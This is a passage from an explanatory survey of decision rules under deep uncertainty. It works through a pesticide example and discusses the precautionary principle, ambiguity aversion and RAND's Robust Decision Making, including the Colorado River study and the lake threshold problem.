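Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below about 0.7 per cent, restriction has the lowest if *p* is above about 69 per cent, and the hedge has the lowest in between. The experts who say 2 per cent and 50 per cent can therefore disagree about *p* and still both recommend the hedge. They needn't agree on the probability of the moderate future either, because even if it were zero, the hedge would still be best for *p* from about 1.4 to 70 per cent.

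That range depends on how well the hedge works. If the hedge lost 700 in a catastrophe instead of 300, it would be the best option only when the probability of catastrophe was between about 1.6 and 28 per cent, and the two experts would again recommend different options.

Someone with no idea of the probabilities might treat the three futures as equally likely. The average losses are then about 347 for doing nothing, 112 for the hedge and 207 for restriction, so the hedge is again the best choice. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this method essentially arbitrary. (*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind of deep uncertainty in which people can list the outcomes but can't put probabilities on them.) The method's result depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. If the analyst lists five versions of the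 catastrophe, one for each of five crops, equal weighting gives catastrophe a five in seven chance, and restriction has the lowest average loss.

### When the restriction can cause a catastrophe

The table leaves out anything terrible that a ban might cause. In a fourth possible future, the pesticide is harmless and a new crop pest arrives that nothing else can kill. If the government has banned the pesticide, no factory is making it and the country loses 900 in ruined harvests. If it has done nothing, the loss is 0, and with the hedge it is 10.

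The worst losses are now 1,000 for doing nothing, 300 for the hedge and 900 for restriction, so maximin switches to the hedge. The pesticide is no safer than before, and nobody has said how likely the crop pest is. Maximin would make the same switch whether the chance of the pest was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion.

Under minimax regret, the hedge is still the best choice, and restriction, with a largest regret of 900, now ranks below doing nothing. Under expected loss, a one-in-a-million chance of the pest hardly changes the earlier range. But if that chance is more than about 3 per cent, and the moderate future still has a 20 per cent chance, restriction is never the best choice, however likely the pollinator collapse is.

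In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) uses cases of this kind to show how strong precaution can forbid every option, including doing nothing. He criticizes a strong version of the *precautionary principle*, which requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The Wingspread Statement, which environmentalists, scientists and officials drew up in 1998, comes close to this version. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm" and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

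Sunstein objects that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because people can die whichever way the government decides. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market but also delays medicines that would have saved lives. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A ban on genetically modified crops guards against ecological damage but may deny cheaper, healthier food to people in poor countries.

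People still feel they can use the precautionary principle to make decisions. Sunstein argues that this is because they consider only some of the risks. They mind losses from a change more than gains they miss out on, and they tend to see nature as benign and new technology as dangerous. A minister who has been reading about pesticides killing bees, but hasn't thought about crop pests, will see a ban as obviously precautionary.

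Sunstein sees some use for weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as Rio Principle 15. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain that warming was a problem.

### Can a precautionary rule avoid contradicting itself?

The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the precautionary principle can guide decisions if its users choose the right version for each case. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that each version in Steel's account has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be *proportional*, which requires consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that a version must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* means, roughly,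 that among the precautions that pass this test, the less costly one is better.

One possible rule excludes any option that has a scientifically plausible way of causing a loss above 500. With the original three futures, it excludes doing nothing but allows both the hedge and restriction. The hedge is then the more efficient choice because its losses are far smaller in the benign and moderate futures. Once the crop pest is a plausible danger, the rule excludes restriction too, so a government can consistently use the rule to justify the hedge but not a ban.

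If the limit is lowered from 500 to 250 and all four futures stay in the table, the rule excludes every option, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. Steel would say that this version fails and that the government needs another, with a higher limit on harm or a stricter standard of evidence. That is a good answer to the claim that all precaution contradicts itself, but much of the dispute is then about which limit to choose, and people who want a ban will say that the crop pest isn't plausible enough to count.

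In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson raised a different objection, that precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) explains one of these requirements with an example that also shows where the conflict comes from. One option gives a 25 per cent chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Another gives a 15 per cent chance each of gaining 10 and losing 10, and a 35 per cent chance each of gaining 5 and losing 5. The second option has a smaller chance of the best result but also a smaller chance of the worst.

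Peterson requires that some reduction in the chance of a disaster exactly make up for a lower chance of the best result. Both options average zero, so suppose that the trade-off balances here and the options are equally good. If only the loss of 10 counts as a disaster, however, the second option is much less likely to bring one. It is therefore preferable under the precautionary principle, which contradicts the assumption that the two are equally good.

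Boyer-Kassem would drop the requirement that the two changes can balance, because people who think disasters deserve special treatment don't accept that better odds of a good harvest can make up for them. He adds that Peterson's argument works only if the decision-maker can list every possible outcome, whereas some writers think precaution matters most when nobody can. For example, the chemists who introduced the gases that later damaged the ozone layer did not foresee that damage.

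These replies show that a believer in precaution can avoid the contradiction. But a government that refused all trade-offs would have to give up any number of good harvests for a modest cut in the chance of disaster.

### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Another way to defend precaution is to use maximin only in cases that suit it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), borrowing conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Gardiner starts with a choice between two gambles. In one you get either $100 or a bullet, and in the other you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take the second. He thinks maximin is reasonable in cases that resemble this one, where:

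1. nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. the decision-makers care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The fourth condition, that outcomes be realistic, excludes Pascal's mugger and an invented crop pest. It also reintroduces some reliance on probability, because calling an outcome unrealistic means judging it very unlikely.

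If the government could choose only between doing nothing and the hedge, the other conditions would fit well, because the hedge gives up at most 10 and avoids a possible loss of 1,000.

Full restriction fits Gardiner's conditions much less well. The government would have to care little about giving up 190 in the benign future compared with the hedge. The hedge's worst loss of 300 would also have to be unacceptable while restriction's worst loss of 220 was tolerable, which could be true if, say, any loss above 250 would bankrupt the country. Without some such threshold, the conditions support the hedge over doing nothing, but not full restriction over the hedge.

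Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions for using maximin because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein denies that the economy could manage the cost. He argues that if countries really followed maximin, they would cut emissions so hard and so fast that energy prices would soar and many people would become poorer. He similarly argues that removing the worst case from artificial intelligence would also remove very large gains in money, health and safety.

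Gardiner's defenders therefore face a dilemma. If people can remove a catastrophic risk by giving up almost nothing, they hardly need a principle to tell them to do it. If they must give up a great deal, the second condition fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply from the economist Jonathan Aldred, who argues that some outcomes may be so bad that no ordinary gain could outweigh them. The second condition would then hold however much people gave up. Many people would say this about human extinction. But then the conditions set no limit on what people should give up, and they have the same problem as Taleb and colleagues' rule when the restriction also carries a risk of ruin.

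Gardiner also claims that his principle matches people's intuitions about clear cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of different practices from navigation match those intuitions better than any single principle.

Economists have long made the more basic objection that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. Suppose one option almost certainly brings great wealth but carries a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible, while the other is sure to turn out very badly, though not quite that badly. Maximin picks the second. Sunstein replies that maximin is a rule for people who have no probabilities, so an example that includes them doesn't count against it.

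He accepts that the complaint has force if people know the probability lies within a narrow band. If the government knew only that the chance of a pollinator collapse was between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, it would have no reliable single figure, but it would still be foolish to follow maximin in the original table, since doing nothing has an expected loss of about 8 and restriction about 200. Sunstein thinks most regulatory problems come with a band of some sort and complete ignorance is rare. So Gardiner's first condition, taken strictly, will exclude many of the decisions governments face.

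### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

Sunstein attacks the strong precautionary principle, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he holds that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People often don't grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophic event can be. Politicians have an incentive to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. Finally, probabilities are sometimes unavailable.

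The legal scholar Farber (2022) describes several versions of the principle in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*. Under the mildest, regulators should take account of catastrophes even if they are very unlikely. That alone can change a decision. If officials leave the catastrophic column out of the pesticide table and give the moderate future a 20 per cent chance, doing nothing has an expected loss of 8 and the hedge has one of 13, so they do nothing. If they include the column and give catastrophe even a 1 per cent chance, they hedge.

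A stronger version adds a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on what it costs. The hedge is cheap enough to be easily justified under this version. The strongest version requires officials to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it, which is close to maximin. Sunstein thinks this sometimes makes sense, but warns in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that eliminating the worst case can cause much more serious problems than it solves.

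Sunstein's later article *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but his *Averting Catastrophe* says that it may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous. The article mostly explains this apparent inconsistency. It lists four situations in which maximin is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is so likely or so bad that minimizing expected loss would also require removing it. In the other two, fat tails and a complete absence of probabilities, Sunstein remains cautious about using maximin if removing the danger would cost a great deal or prevent large gains. He adds that a new technology may bring "miracles", which are unlikely but enormous benefits.

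When the probabilities are disputed, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what officials would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that a new technology, compared with a ban, might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, the government would ban the technology, but if it could easily bear the loss, it should probably allow it. If the possible benefit were $10 million and the possible loss $2 billion, a ban would look much better.

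This advice is useful because officials can often answer these questions when they can't give a probability. It works best when the amounts are very unequal, as they are here. In the pesticide case, choosing restriction over the hedge means giving up 190 in the benign future to save 80 in the catastrophic one, which is worthwhile or not depending on how likely each future is. Someone who recommends restriction in the original table has in effect judged that the catastrophe is more likely than not.

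### Ambiguity aversion

Many people avoid options with unknown probabilities even when nothing catastrophic is involved. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones, and the other holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture. You choose an urn, bet on a colour, and win $100 if you draw a ball of that colour.

Farber reports that most people prefer the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. This is hard to explain with any single estimate of the unknown urn's mixture. If you avoid the unknown urn when betting on red because you think it is less than half red, you must think it is more than half blue, so you should choose it when betting on blue. People who avoid it both times show *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities.

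The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this into a decision rule in 1989. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) lists their work among the theories that represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the rule, you calculate each option's expected result for every probability in the set, then choose the option whose worst expected result is highest. If you think the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, a bet on red is worth $30 at worst, and so is a bet on blue. Either bet on the known urn is worth $50, so you choose the known urn whichever colour you bet on.

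If the government's experts put the chance of a pollinator collapse anywhere from 2 to 50 per cent, each option in the original table has its highest expected loss at 50 per cent. That loss is 508 for doing nothing, 158 for the hedge and 210 for restriction, so the government hedges. If the range of probabilities runs from 0 to 100 per cent, the rule becomes maximin.

This gives the most pessimistic estimate a lot of influence over the decision. If one more expert joins the panel and estimates 75 per cent, the highest expected losses become about 758, 231 and 215, and the government bans the pesticide, even if everyone else on the panel thinks the newcomer is wrong. A later model by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji avoids this by weighting each estimate by its credibility. But Farber notes that people who are deeply uncertain may not be able to supply the weights.

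Critics say that ambiguity aversion is irrational, because no consistent set of beliefs about the unknown urn explains the choices. They can add that it costs money. Suppose you own two tickets, one paying $100 if the ball from the unknown urn is red and the other paying $100 if it is blue. You value each at $30, so when a dealer offers you $31 for each, you sell both for $62, even though together they were certain to pay $100.

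Selling the tickets at a loss would be a bad mistake, but the rule doesn't require it. The loss comes from valuing the tickets separately. Someone who applies the rule to both together will see that the pair pays $100 whatever happens, and will refuse to sell.

Farber replies more broadly that people in a laboratory know the urn contains only red and blue balls and that the experimenter will pay. Outside the laboratory, two models that give completely different answers are a sign that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may be something neither model allows for. The urn might contain green balls, or the prize might never arrive. Farber compares dealing with a foreign leader known to be unpredictable with having no idea who is leading the country from one day to the next. It is reasonable to dislike the second situation more.

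This is a good defence of being wary, but it doesn't always settle what to do. It helps when one option is familiar and the other isn't. When the government understands neither what the pesticide does to insects nor what a ban would do to harvests, a dislike of the unknown counts against both options.

Precaution may not need ambiguity aversion. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a better basis for the precautionary principle is *risk avoidance*, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Sunstein's example is that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is only $19.80. For the same reason, a town council could spend slightly more on a dike than the expected flood damage without having to claim that its engineers'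 figures were unreliable.

### Weighting the best and worst cases

Farber thinks that maximin is too blunt when precaution is expensive, and suggests giving some weight to the best case as well. The worst case gets a weight of *α*, between 0 and 1, and the best case gets 1 − *α*. The rule is the same as maximin when *α* is 1, and depends only on the best case when *α* is 0.

In the original pesticide table, the scores are 1,000*α* for doing nothing, 10 + 290*α* for the hedge and 200 + 20*α* for restriction. The hedge has the lowest score for any *α* from about 1.4 to 70 per cent, so a fairly optimistic minister and a fairly pessimistic one would both choose it. Adding the crop pest changes restriction's score to 200 + 700*α*, which is worse than the hedge's score for every *α*.

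The same method can combine two models when each gives an expected loss. The coastal town's engineers put the expected flood damage at €8 million a year under one model and €400,000 under the other. The weighted loss exceeds the dike's yearly cost of €1 million if *α* is above about 8 per cent, so only a very optimistic council would refuse to build.

Farber likes the rule partly because officials and voters can follow it. They have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be when weighing them. These are largely value judgements, and he would rather have elected or appointed officials make them openly than leave them hidden in an expert's model. In *Uncertainty* (2012), Farber concludes that the rule supports a highly precautionary approach to climate change and a less precautionary one to nanotechnology.

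The limits of 1.4 and 70 per cent are the same as when the government minimised expected loss and the moderate future had no chance, because *α* enters the calculation exactly as the probability of the worst case would. A minister who sets *α* at 30 per cent makes the same choice as someone who believes the catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance and the best case will happen otherwise. That may be right if experts have no idea how likely the catastrophe is. If nearly all of them put the chance below 1 per cent, 30 per cent is a very heavy weight, and the minister should have to explain it.

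The rule also leaves out all outcomes between the extremes. Farber mentions a variant that adds a third term for the expected value of these middle outcomes. This variant suits problems where people understand ordinary results well and extreme ones badly. He doesn't think any one method is best for every decision, and treats the methods as tools for making the judgements clearer.

Helgeson points out that decision theorists' rules apply only after someone has listed the options, the possible futures and the result of each option in each future. In the pesticide case, that list matters at least as much as the rule. Maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices when the table has three futures, but both lead to the hedge once a future with the crop pest is added.

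## Testing plans against many possible futures

The pesticide table had three futures, and adding a fourth changed the maximin choice. In *Robust Decision Making*, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at the research organisation RAND, a computer tests each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts then look for features shared by the futures in which a plan fails.

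Robust Decision Making grew out of an argument at RAND about what computer models are for. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, analysts who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged the colleagues who ran them to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody trusted the models' predictions. Robust Decision Making is based on the idea that a model too poor to forecast with may still show which assumptions a plan depends on.

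### How the method works

Suppose the coastal town uses the method. The council, its engineers and the residents first list four things:

- the uncertainties they can't control, such as how far the sea will rise, how much stronger storms will get and how fast the town will grow
- the options, such as different dike heights, pumps, or moving houses inland
- a model that connects the two, here a calculation of how often water would overtop the dike and what it would damage
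- the measures of success, such as flood damage below a certain level and a cost within the budget.

The computer then selects many combinations of values for the uncertainties. Each combination is one future, and the model calculates how each plan would perform in it. Five plans and 1,000 futures give 5,000 results. The analysts search these for the conditions that make a plan miss its goals, revise the plan to cope with them, and test it again. Finally, they show the council what it would give up by choosing each remaining plan.

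Analysts using this method start with a plan and work out the conditions under which it would fail. In an ordinary analysis, they first agree on probabilities and then calculate the best option. Engineers who disagree about how fast ice sheets melt may still agree that a particular dike fails if the sea rises by more than 80 centimetres.

Analysts can add probabilities at the end of the analysis. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert of whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of values that reproduced the economic history of the previous fifty years, and used a computer search to make the set as varied as possible. This left 1,611 futures, whose mid-century emissions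 differed by up to a factor of ten.

They then mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities, one for serious climate damage and one for markets being slow to adopt new technology. Readers could find their own beliefs on the map. The tax alone was better when both probabilities were low, and the combination was better over most of the rest of the map. Choosing the combination where the tax alone was better made the outcome only slightly worse, but choosing the tax alone where the combination was better made it much worse. Finally, a computer search of the inputs left out of the map found no futures that would overturn this conclusion.

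### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

*Scenario discovery* turns a list of futures in which a plan fails into a short description that is more useful to decision-makers. For example, analysts could summarise 200 futures in which a dike fails for a council as "the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres and storms get at least 10 per cent stronger". They judge a description by its *coverage*, which is the share of all failures that fit it, and its *density*, which is the share of futures fitting it that are failures.

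Suppose the town's plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. Here are three possible descriptions, each adding a condition to the one before:

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea rises more than 60 cm | 350 | 185 | 92.5% | 53% |
| And storms get at least 10% stronger | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| And the town at least doubles in size | 100 | 95 | 47.5% | 95% |

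The first description covers nearly every future in which the dike fails, but also many in which it holds. The dike fails in nearly all the futures that fit the third description, but that description leaves out more than half of the failures. The second is probably the most useful to the council, though someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger might prefer the first.

A common algorithm for finding such descriptions starts with all the futures, which in this example have a density of 20 per cent. It cuts a thin slice off one end of one uncertainty's range, choosing the slice whose removal raises the density most, and repeats this many times. As density rises, coverage falls, and the analyst decides where to stop. Descriptions with fewer conditions are better, other things being equal, because people have to understand and act on them.

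A density of 83 per cent means that the dike failed in 83 per cent of the futures the analysts ran under those conditions. This is not the dike's chance of failing under those conditions, because the density depends on which futures the analysts chose to run. If they had run more futures in which the sea rises by 61 centimetres and fewer in which it rises by a metre, the density would probably have been lower, even though the actual risk to the dike would have been the same.

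### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) equally between the upper and lower states, and a 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began to study whether the river could meet these demands up to 2060.

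The partners used 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, drawn from historical records, reconstructions of the distant past and climate models. They combined each with six scenarios for water demand and two for reservoir operations, which gave 23,508 futures. The Bureau's model simulated the river and its 12 main reservoirs month by month in each one. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New generation water planners confronts change along Colorado River* reports more than 100,000 simulations in total, about the number needed to test current management and four alternatives in every future.

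The search for failures focused on two of the several measures of success. The upper states should send at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year downstream, averaged over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, should stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

Current management missed these goals in many futures. Scenario discovery showed that the lower states were vulnerable if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. The partners called this condition "Low Historical Supply" because it had occurred in the historical record. In the warmer futures from the climate models, the same shortage could occur even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past. The upper states were vulnerable to a steeper decline in flow that appeared only in the climate projections.

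The partners then put together four packages of measures. One concentrated on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third included everything in either of those, and the fourth only what they had in common. In each simulation, measures came into use one by one as reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set values. (The next section explains how planners choose such triggers.)

In futures with declining flow, the reliability and all-inclusive packages did best at keeping Lake Mead above the critical level, but they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. The common package limited costs, and most parties could accept its measures, but it could not reduce the danger as much. The all-inclusive package contained measures that some parties might never accept.

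The study did not choose among the four, but it identified measures that helped consistently. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists saving water in cities and on farms, and removing salt from groundwater. The states and the Bureau went ahead with developing the measures they would be least likely to regret and left the more expensive and disputed ones for later.

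In 2015 Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, extended the work by comparing adaptive plans with two fixed ones, leaving management as it was and building everything at once. Leaving management unchanged did badly in dry futures, and building everything did badly in wet ones. The adaptive plans had lower regret across the range, though they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in flow is around 30 per cent, all the measures the study considered will probably be insufficient, and the region will need larger changes such as water markets or new pricing.

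The fourth premise of the argument for acting early is that some plans do acceptably across the whole disputed range, but none of the plans the partners tested on the Colorado did. The method still helped them see which measures to start with and in which conditions even the full list would not be enough. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the unexpected severity and length of the drought then under way as a sign of how uncertain the basin's future is.

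### A lake with an unknown threshold

The Colorado study compared plans, but it can't show whether looking for robust plans works better than the decision rules in the previous section. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) tested this on a simulated lake. People benefit from activities that pollute the lake, but if the pollution passes an unknown threshold, the lake becomes *eutrophic*, or so full of nutrients that algae take over, and it may never recover.

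Lempert and Collins represented this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one. They compared five ways of deciding how much to pollute: maximising expected utility, a precautionary rule, and three versions of robustness. The three versions were giving up some of the best possible performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, seeking acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open.

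An example with invented numbers shows how the rules can lead to different choices. A community can pollute its lake a little, a moderate amount or a lot, which brings in €10 million, €16 million or €20 million respectively. If the lake collapses, the community loses €100 million. Scientists' best estimates of the chance of collapse for these three levels of pollution are zero, 1 per cent and 3 per cent, but they can't rule out more pessimistic estimates of 1, 5 and 30 per cent.

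| Pollution | Expected result, best estimate | Expected result, pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 9 |
| Moderate | 15 | 11 |
| High | 17 | −10 |

*Millions of euros.*

Someone who maximises expected utility on the best estimate will choose high pollution. A strict precautionary rule requires low pollution, because it is the only option with no chance of collapse on that estimate. Moderate pollution is the robust choice because it does 2 worse than high pollution if the best estimate is right and 21 better if it is wrong. High pollution is worth choosing only for someone who is more than about 91 per cent confident in the best estimate.

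In the experiment, all three robust rules led to similar strategies, so a planner may not need to decide exactly what "robust" means. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust rules keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults. They also found that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one only if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

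The illustration shows why both conditions matter. If the scientists were sure of their best estimate, moderate pollution would waste €2 million. If moderate pollution weren't available, the community would have to choose between giving up €7 million if the best estimate was right and risking €19 million if the pessimistic one was.

Other work on the lake problem supports the warning about optimising. Uncertain Futures' reading list, *The Lake Problem*, includes a 2003 study by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock in which people who maximise expected utility cause the lake to collapse periodically because they are uncertain about the threshold. But these results all come from a simple simulated lake that researchers chose because it has a threshold. Robust rules would probably have less of an advantage in a problem where damage builds up gradually.

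### Giving up a little on average to improve the worst cases

In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) applied similar ideas to a much bigger problem. They define robustness as accepting a slightly lower expected result in exchange for much better results in the worst cases. They used a version of Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy and added a threshold beyond which a major system of Atlantic currents shuts down permanently.

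Four things were uncertain: how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, how quickly the economy becomes less dependent on carbon, how much damage a shutdown of the currents would do, and whether they are sensitive to warming at all. Combining eleven values for each of the first three with two for the last gives 2,662 futures. The researchers chose the values so that all the futures were equally likely.

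One decision rule maximised the average well-being *W* over all these futures. Another maximised

*β* × (average *W*) + (1 − *β*) × (average *W* in the worst 1 per cent of futures)

where *β*, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. The last rule maximised the average but required the worst 1 per cent, about 27 futures, to average at least a certain level. McInerney and colleagues used the worst 1 per cent because the single worst case kept getting worse as they sampled more futures, which is the problem of fat tails again.

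With full confidence in the probabilities, the best plan cut emissions by about 15 per cent in 2015 and 40 per cent in 2100. With no confidence, it cut them by more than 20 per cent in 2015, about 80 per cent in 2100 and 100 per cent by around 2135. In this case, the more robust plans require more spending early.

The researchers scored the plans on a scale set by the results if nobody cuts emissions, with 0 as the worst and 100 as the best. Going from full confidence to none lowers the average score from roughly 89 to 86 and raises the average for the worst 1 per cent from roughly 45 to 65. The last part of that improvement is very small and lowers the overall average sharply, so a planner might stop just before it. The plan with the best average does best if the climate turns out to be mild and worst if it turns out to be very sensitive.

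McInerney and colleagues also asked what would happen if people learned in 2075 whether the Atlantic currents are sensitive to warming. Only planners with partial confidence in the probabilities changed their plans much. Those with full confidence hardly changed theirs, because the threshold for a shutdown had never mattered much to them. Those with no confidence also hardly changed theirs, because they were already making deep emissions cuts to guard against a very sensitive climate, which would be disastrous with or without a shutdown.

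This approach deals with only part of the problem of deep uncertainty. To know which futures are in the worst 1 per cent, a planner needs probabilities, and *β* represents doubt about those same probabilities. The researchers had to supply some of them themselves, including even odds that the currents are sensitive to warming. They don't claim that any of the three rules is right. They think an analyst should show the trade-offs of each choice and leave a government to decide how much worse an average result to accept.

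### Which futures, and what is good enough?

Critics of these methods can point out that a robustness score depends on choices the analysts make before the computer runs. Suppose the town is choosing between a low dike and a high one. The council finds the low dike acceptable if the sea rises by up to 80 centimetres. It finds the high dike acceptable if the sea rises by between 40 and 160 centimetres, because below 40 too much of the money would have been wasted.

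If the analysts run futures spread evenly from no sea level rise to a rise of 1 metre, the low dike is acceptable in 80 per cent of them and the high dike in 60 per cent. If they extend the range to 2 metres, the low dike is acceptable in only 40 per cent and the high dike still in 60 per cent. The ranking reverses because the analysts chose a wider range, without any new evidence about the sea.

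The limit set for acceptable loss can matter just as much. In the original pesticide table, if the limit is 250, a ban succeeds in all three futures and the hedge in two. If the limit is 300, both succeed in all three. If it is 150, the hedge still succeeds in two but a ban succeeds in none.

Robust Decision Making partly addresses both points. The people involved choose the futures and the limits together and can change them after seeing the results. Analysts can also report the conditions under which a plan fails instead of giving it a score. For example, the finding that the low dike fails if the sea rises by more than 80 centimetres holds however many futures they ran above or below that level. But they can find such conditions only among the uncertainties they put into the model. If nobody thinks to include river flooding, they won't find that the dike fails when the river floods.

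Building a model also takes time and money that many planners don't have. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tried using a large language model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, to draft models from everyday descriptions of a problem. They asked it to identify the options, goals and uncertainties, suggest how different people might see the problem, and write the simulation code. After a few rounds of human correction, it produced acceptable models of the lake problem and of a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market.

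This could help planners notice things they would otherwise leave out, but both problems were hypothetical. The lake problem is also an easy test, because a standard program for it is publicly available and the language model may have been trained on it. Pei and colleagues included the electricity problem partly for that reason. They checked whether the models were sound but didn't test whether the models helped anyone make better decisions.

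### Does counting futures assume probabilities?

*Robust satisficing* means choosing plans that are good enough in as many futures as possible, instead of looking for the best plan. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a sound rule for people who say they have no probabilities for those futures.

A plan that is best on someone's best estimate may be terrible on other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers sometimes picture these estimates as a committee whose members each hold a different set of probabilities. Someone who maximises expected value on a best guess listens to only one member. Someone who follows the previous section's rule, and judges each plan by its worst expected result, also listens to one member at a time, which is how a single expert with an estimate of 75 per cent could get the pesticide banned. Robust satisficing seems fairer because the choice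 depends on how many members would find a plan acceptable.

However, someone has to decide how much each part of the committee counts before we can say that more members approve of one plan than another, and this looks very much like giving each estimate a probability. If the town gives equal weight to its two flood estimates, 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, it can average them and get about 1 in 95. It then has a single probability and could have maximised expected value from the start.

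Mogensen and Thorstad suggest solving this problem by allowing that every member of the committee could be wrong. When evidence is poor, the right response may be to keep the whole range of estimates without assuming that one of them is the true probability. In that case, the weight given to a group of estimates is not the chance that the group includes the true probability, so there is no reason to average the estimates.

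They aren't sure how convincing this is. People who use Robust Decision Making often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that true probabilities exist. The reply also doesn't work for the more common kind of analysis, which counts futures instead of probability estimates. Exactly one future will happen, so counting futures equally is hard to distinguish from treating them as equally likely. In the comparison of the two dikes, for example, extending the range to 2 metres has the same effect on the scores as deciding that a very large rise is more likely.

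This objection is strong against anyone who picks the plan with the highest count and claims not to have relied on probabilities. It is weaker against Robalino and Lempert, who used their results to show which beliefs favour each policy and left readers to judge which beliefs were reasonable. The Colorado partners likewise didn't need to count futures to learn that an eight-year drought would cause a shortage.

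### Why settle for good enough?

A planner can judge how robust a plan is by counting the futures in which it is acceptable, or by counting those in which it is the best available. Mogensen and Thorstad defend the first method by comparing it with voting.

Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The combination wins. Now suppose there are two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy, and its supporters split evenly between them. If each voter can choose only one policy, the tax alone wins by 40 per cent to 30 and 30, although most voters like it less than either version of the combination. Under *approval voting*, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the combination can vote for both versions instead of splitting their vote.

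Counting the futures in which a plan is best has the same fault as the first voting system, because similar plans split the wins between them. Analysts can divide almost any plan into several similar ones, such as dikes of 1 metre, 1.1 metres and so on. Counting the futures in which a plan is acceptable avoids this fault, but only if the standard for acceptability doesn't depend on the other options available.

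In Robust Decision Making, whether a plan is acceptable often depends on which other options are considered, because analysts commonly call a plan acceptable if its regret is small, and adding an option can raise the regret of the others. In the pesticide case, adding the overpriced insurance policy raised the hedge's regret. With a limit of 100 on regret, the hedge is acceptable in all three futures without the policy, but in only two with it. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed limit on the loss itself, which avoids this problem.

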